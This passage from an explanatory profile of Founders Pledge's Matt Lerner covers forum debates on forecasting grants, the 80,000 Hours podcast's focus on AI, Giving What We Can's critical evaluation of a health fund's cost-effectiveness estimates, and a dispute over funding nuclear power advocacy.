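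Abramovitch agreed that people use "forecasting" for too many things and said he had meant prediction markets and judgmental forecasting, which still covers the work Lerner was defending. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the main recipients of the money, answered separately that its research had informed some very important decisions but many of the details were confidential. Abramovitch replied that people with jobs in forecasting should expect to overrate it.

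### Talking about AI to people who are tired of it

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, runs a long-form interview podcast that once covered a wide range of subjects. In November 2025, Hutchinson announced in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that about 80 per cent of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future.

Lerner replied that he thought AI was critically important but now listened to the show much less, partly because he thought about AI enough at work. He had also stopped sharing many episodes with friends outside effective altruism, most of whom were sick of the subject. He thought some of them would happily have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. He worried that the show was "preaching to various existing choirs" when it could do more good by reaching people who have power but no settled views on AI.

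Rob Wiblin, the main host, largely agreed. He had already begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, and he said he needed less predictable guests and a wider range of topics. But he didn't accept that a less interesting show must have less influence, since a dry policy podcast can be very useful to the people who need it. He also pointed out that YouTube's recommendations can bring a familiar argument about AI to people who have never heard it.

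Lerner thanked him for the point about YouTube, which is a problem for his argument. Several other forum users had also stopped recommending the show, but they are existing fans. Hutchinson said that most of the past year's growth had come from YouTube, where viewers rarely find new episodes through a subscription, so someone who comes for an episode on vaccines may never see the one on AI.

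## How does he think grants should be judged, and who disagrees?

On 3 December 2024, Lerner replied on the EA Forum to an outside review of the Global Health and Development Fund, one of the managed funds his team runs. The reviewers had found mistakes in the fund's cost-effectiveness estimates and declined to recommend it. His reply is the fullest public statement of how he thinks grants should be judged. He agreed that the fund should make fewer mistakes, but argued that a well-run fund will always make some.

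### What "ten times cash" means

The fund aims for grants that do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. To calculate this multiple, researchers have to put different benefits on one scale, using exchange rates called moral weights. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* compares benefits such as saving a life with giving someone in a low-income country a year's income.

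Suppose saving a life counts as much as 100 of those extra years of income. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 then does the equivalent of 20 such years per $1,000. If a life counts for only 50, the charity's multiple of cash halves, even though the charity hasn't changed.

One way to choose the weights is to ask people. GiveWell has surveyed its own donors and commissioned a survey of people in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. Both GiveWell and Founders Pledge have also used the views of their own staff, who are judging for people whose lives are very different from theirs.

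Lerner co-wrote *Measuring Good Better* (2022) with Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute. It collects short conference talks in which five organisations explained how they measure good. GiveWell's Olivia Larsen said her organisation needs moral weights to compare its charities that raise incomes with those that save young children. Evaluators can disagree about the evidence as well as the weights. According to Prospect, GiveWell later argued that Plant's institute had overstated the benefits of giving to the charity StrongMinds over the Against Malaria Foundation.

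### The evaluation

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, used to recommend the fund simply because Founders Pledge managed it. In 2023 it began recommending only funds whose managers it had examined. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers announced in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (27 November 2024) that the fund was not among those recommended.

According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, the reviewers asked for information, identified the questions that would decide the evaluation, and consulted the evaluator and outside experts about them. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. For the Founders Pledge evaluation, they examined three grants in detail, choosing relatively large ones because they expected Founders Pledge to have put more work into those.

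They found a serious problem in each. One estimate had an extra zero in an input, and correcting it cut the result from 42x to 12x. The mistake was discovered only when the fund considered a later grant to the same organisation.

Another grant was for work that reduces deaths among children above a certain age, but the researchers had applied the reduction to deaths throughout childhood. Most childhood deaths occur in the first few months of life, so this overstated the benefit by about 50 per cent. The corrected estimate fell below 10x.

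The remaining grant depended on a new technology being widely adopted. The fund put the chance of that at 35 per cent, which the reviewers thought it hadn't justified well enough. About six months later, the fund used 25 per cent without explaining the change. At 25 per cent, the original grant also falls below 10x.

These two estimates can't have been far above the 10x bar. One was 50 per cent too high and fell below 10x when corrected, so it was originally below 15x. If the technology grant's value is proportional to the chance of adoption, its original estimate was below 14x. The extra zero was a much bigger mistake, but that grant still passed.

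Three grants is a small sample. Rosie Bettle, the senior researcher who had run the fund, listed 20 grants it made since January 2023. Still, if only a third of the fund's estimates had a serious problem, the chance of finding one in all three would be about 4 per cent. But the 35 per cent figure was a judgement and may not count as a mistake. At the same rate, the chance of finding at least two clear mistakes in three grants would be about 26 per cent, so the sample is worrying but far from conclusive.

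The reviewers' other concern was staffing. Bettle had recently left, and they saw too little peer review to be confident that the fund would be as good under someone new. In particular, they wanted more red-teaming, in which colleagues deliberately look for flaws.

Whitfield and Hoeijmakers stressed that they had not shown the fund to be worse than GiveWell's recommendations, and thought it might already be as good. They also praised it for backing promising young organisations, several of them before GiveWell did. Vasco Grilo, a forum user, asked how they could think the fund might be as good after finding major problems in every grant they checked. Whitfield answered that the fund might have been cautious enough in its other assumptions to make up for the mistakes, and had left some benefits out of its estimates. Giving What We Can still accepts donations to the fund on its website.

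### Lerner's answer

Lerner called the evaluation "very thorough" and said he understood the decision. But he doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could pass, because the reviewers seemed to be using GiveWell's methods and level of certainty, as well as its results, as the standard. He thought their approach implied three things that Founders Pledge rejects: that a grantmaker needs a long, precise analysis to identify a good grant, that the decision should rest on the estimate alone, and that a fund does best by maximising the calculated value of each grant separately.

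Whitfield said that Giving What We Can rejects it too. A rough estimate would have been enough if it had shown, on cautious assumptions, that a grant beat 10x. The reviewers looked at three grants because they expected a fund that takes risks to have some misses, and they would have tolerated a lower rate of problems than they found.

There is some evidence that smaller grantmakers can pass Giving What We Can's reviews. Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme fell short in 2023, made changes, and won a recommendation in 2024. However, the reviewers compared it with another animal welfare fund, so its success doesn't prove that anyone can match GiveWell in health. Animal Charity Evaluators also has a programme that recommends whole charities, and it objected to the verdict on that programme much as Lerner had objected. It wasn't sure that any such programme could satisfy Giving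 What We Can, and noted that it had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time evaluators, while GiveWell had about 39 researchers.

Lerner's main argument was that making estimates of a grant's impact more precise takes time away from finding new grants. The fund is risk-neutral, so it judges a grant by its average outcome and considers a one-in-ten chance of 100x as good as a certain 10x. Many of its grants are between $50,000 and $200,000, often urgent money for young charities that GiveWell may support later. If a promising charity closes while the fund refines its estimates, donors lose everything the charity might have gone on to do. He has similar doubts about paying for slightly more accurate forecasts.

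Risk neutrality doesn't excuse the mistakes, because a risk-neutral donor still needs the average to be right. The case for less checking depends on what researchers' time costs. As a rough example, suppose one grant in three really achieves 7x, and a check would reveal this in time to move the money to something worth 10x. The check then saves 30 per cent of the money's potential value a third of the time, so skipping it makes sense only if it would cost more than about 10 per cent of the grant.

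For a $100,000 grant, that is $10,000, enough to pay a researcher for a few weeks. But Lerner's team sets its time limits by what else the researcher could achieve, and someone who recommends millions of dollars a year could probably do more than $10,000 worth of good in those weeks. By contrast, GiveWell directed $397 million through 55 grants in 2024, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. For its average grant of $7.2 million, the same check would be worth about $720,000.

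GiveWell makes mistakes too. Its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* acknowledges that it had underestimated how many people would get mosquito nets without its campaigns. Correcting this lowered the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 per cent. So Lerner is right that a mistake doesn't prove a lack of rigour, and right not to give small grants GiveWell's level of scrutiny.

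But the fund could have avoided its clearest mistakes with less scrutiny than that. A colleague could probably have found the extra zero or the wrong death rate in a few hours. The fund also reused old estimates when it considered new grants to the same organisations, so one mistake could affect several decisions. The peer review that Giving What We Can wanted therefore seems worth the time.

A forum user named Jason pointed out that random errors also make a fund's grants look better than they are, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. He imagined 100 possible grants, all worth about 10 units, and estimates with errors with a standard deviation of 3. A fund that picks the 16 highest estimates will think its grants are worth 13 units or more, and about 14.5 on average, when they are no better than the rest.

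Karthik Tadepalli, another user, replied that the problem shrinks when grants differ a lot in their true value, and that good estimates allow for it by using cautious inputs. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the share of a grant's apparent advantage that is real equals V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. With standard deviations of 6 for the true values and 3 for the errors, the share is 80 per cent (36/45). This supports Lerner's case, but gives little support to grants that barely clear the funding bar.

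Lerner also said that the fund's estimates inform its decisions but don't settle them. He wanted to avoid "looking under the lamppost", or favouring whatever is easiest to measure. Whitfield countered that the fund made grants only when the estimate was above 10x, and knew of no grant above 10x that the fund would have considered ineligible. Lerner acknowledged that hard-to-quantify considerations also enter the estimates as subjective inputs. That weakens his defence, because if a researcher's optimism can raise a probability from 25 to 35 per cent and lift a grant above 10x, outsiders need to know the reasons for that probability.

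### Can anyone check the record?

Lerner asked donors to judge the fund by both its past grants and the evaluation. He said that GiveWell or other donors had later confirmed a good number of its choices. Bettle agreed but acknowledged a possible bias, because most or all of the mistakes were Bettle's own and Bettle had since moved to GiveWell. Some grants had been clear successes, and Bettle didn't yet consider any grant a miss, though many were too recent to judge.

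Outsiders can check some of this by comparing the dates of the fund's grants with GiveWell's. Neither Lerner nor Bettle gave a count. GiveWell's later support shows that a more demanding evaluator liked the same charity, but not what the earlier grant achieved or whether the charity would have survived without it. The team also records its less quantifiable reasons in an internal document, which Giving What We Can saw but ordinary donors can't see.

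The lack of misses is also odd for a fund that defends its mistakes by saying it takes risks, since long shots should often fail. It may be too early to see failures, the grants may be safer than Lerner suggests, or perhaps nobody defined failure in advance. His team records forecasts about the charities it recommends and scores them later. Publishing those scores for this fund would give donors a better test than a list of successes.

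Whitfield doubted that the past successes were a good guide to what further donations would achieve. Several were charities started with help from the incubator Ambitious Impact, and there may not be many more like them. It was also unclear whether the new senior researcher would choose grants equally well.

Founders Pledge now lists Katrina Sill as head of the health programme and manager of the fund. It says the team also hired Caitlin McGugan in May 2025, after she had spent six years as a senior researcher at GiveWell. That should improve the estimates, but Giving What We Can hasn't tested whether it has. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covers GiveWell and one other evaluator, which must have been new because the number of programmes ever covered rose from seven to eight. An outside check will matter more if Lerner succeeds in moving more of members' giving into the managed funds.

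### Better giving or the best giving?

Lerner is stricter about which causes Founders Pledge should promote. A member who cares about American schools could give to a better education charity or be persuaded to support a different cause. He wrote in a forum comment that the organisation had discussed this many times and decided that improving giving within a member's favourite field would be "a kind of value drift" that reduced its impact over time.

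Persuading donors to move money from weak programmes to more effective ones can still be worthwhile if the persuasion is cheap enough. Lerner gives the example of moving $1 billion from a programme that saves a life for $1 million to one that does so for $100,000. Persuasion would be worth up to $45 million in that case, so each dollar spent on it would have to move about $22.

The result is the same in multiples of cash. If GiveWell's $5,000 a life is about 10x, the two programmes are worth 0.05x and 0.5x, so each dollar moved from the first to the second gains 0.45x. Moving $22 for each dollar spent therefore gains about 10x. By Lerner's general rule, a gain of only 0.1x is worth pursuing if each dollar spent moves $100, which also comes to 10x. He suggested looking for this kind of leverage in government, at large conventional foundations, and in research that would change how they spend.

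The example assumes that the cheaper programme can spend $1 billion without becoming less effective, that the money would otherwise have stayed where it was, and that the persuasion is certain to work. If the persuasion had a one-in-ten chance of working, it would be worth spending only $4.5 million on it.

The same figures support Lerner's policy for Founders Pledge. Moving a dollar from the $1 million programme to a GiveWell charity gains 9.95x, about 22 times as much as moving it to the $100,000 programme. If members give equal amounts, persuading one in 22 to switch to the GiveWell charity does as much good as persuading all of them to switch to the $100,000 programme. Founders Pledge can probably persuade more than one in 22. Members who received tailored advice in 2022 followed 60 per cent of its recommendations, although they may have been unusually open to persuasion.

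### The argument over nuclear power

In 2026 a forum user named Matthew argued that it was a mistake for climate donors to support nuclear power advocacy. He urged them not to give to the climate funds of Founders Pledge or Giving Green, another climate charity evaluator, while those organisations recommended charities doing such work. Lerner's team had called for much more of this support in Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should (at least) triple*.

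Matthew's main objection was cost. Nuclear plants are huge construction projects, and he thought that winning public support or easing regulation would do little to make them cheaper. Johannes Ackva, who leads climate work at Founders Pledge and posted as jackva in the 2020 lobbying thread, replied that Matthew had offered almost no evidence for this. Ackva blamed high Western costs largely on the decline of the nuclear supply chain, which policy could reverse, and argued that China and India matter more for future emissions than the American market. Donors spend only $10 million to $20 million a year on nuclear work, and Ackva thought they neglect it partly because environmental philanthropy grew out of the anti-nuclear movement.

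They also disagreed about how much of the team's climate work was nuclear. Matthew's estimates ranged from 17 per cent, counting only grants specifically about nuclear power, to 46 per cent, counting related grants too. Ackva said the broader method would make the portfolio 50 per cent nuclear and 49 per cent advanced geothermal, because most grants support several technologies. Only one grant in 2024 and 2025 was for nuclear power alone.

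Matthew answered that China had added over 430 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the previous year and typically adds about 3 gigawatts of nuclear a year. Nuclear plants run for more of the year, but even if each gigawatt produces five times as much electricity, renewables added nearly 30 times as much. This is strong evidence that renewables are winning, but it doesn't show whether another dollar of philanthropy would do more for the technology that donors neglect, which was Ackva's point. Still, Matthew was right that neglect alone doesn't justify a grant, and that funders should explain how their grants would bring costs down.

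Lerner then ended the discussion. He told Matthew that the replies hadn't addressed the main disagreement or what Founders Pledge saw as misrepresentations of its work. He said he had asked Ackva not to continue, to save the team's time. He also asked why Matthew hadn't contacted the team before publishing. Matthew had already said there were reasons, but a public forum wasn't the place to discuss them.

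Giving Green's experience suggests that contact would have helped. Matthew had sent it a draft, and Giving Green says he corrected several errors in response. Giving Green promised to add the cost of nuclear power to its published research as a counterargument.
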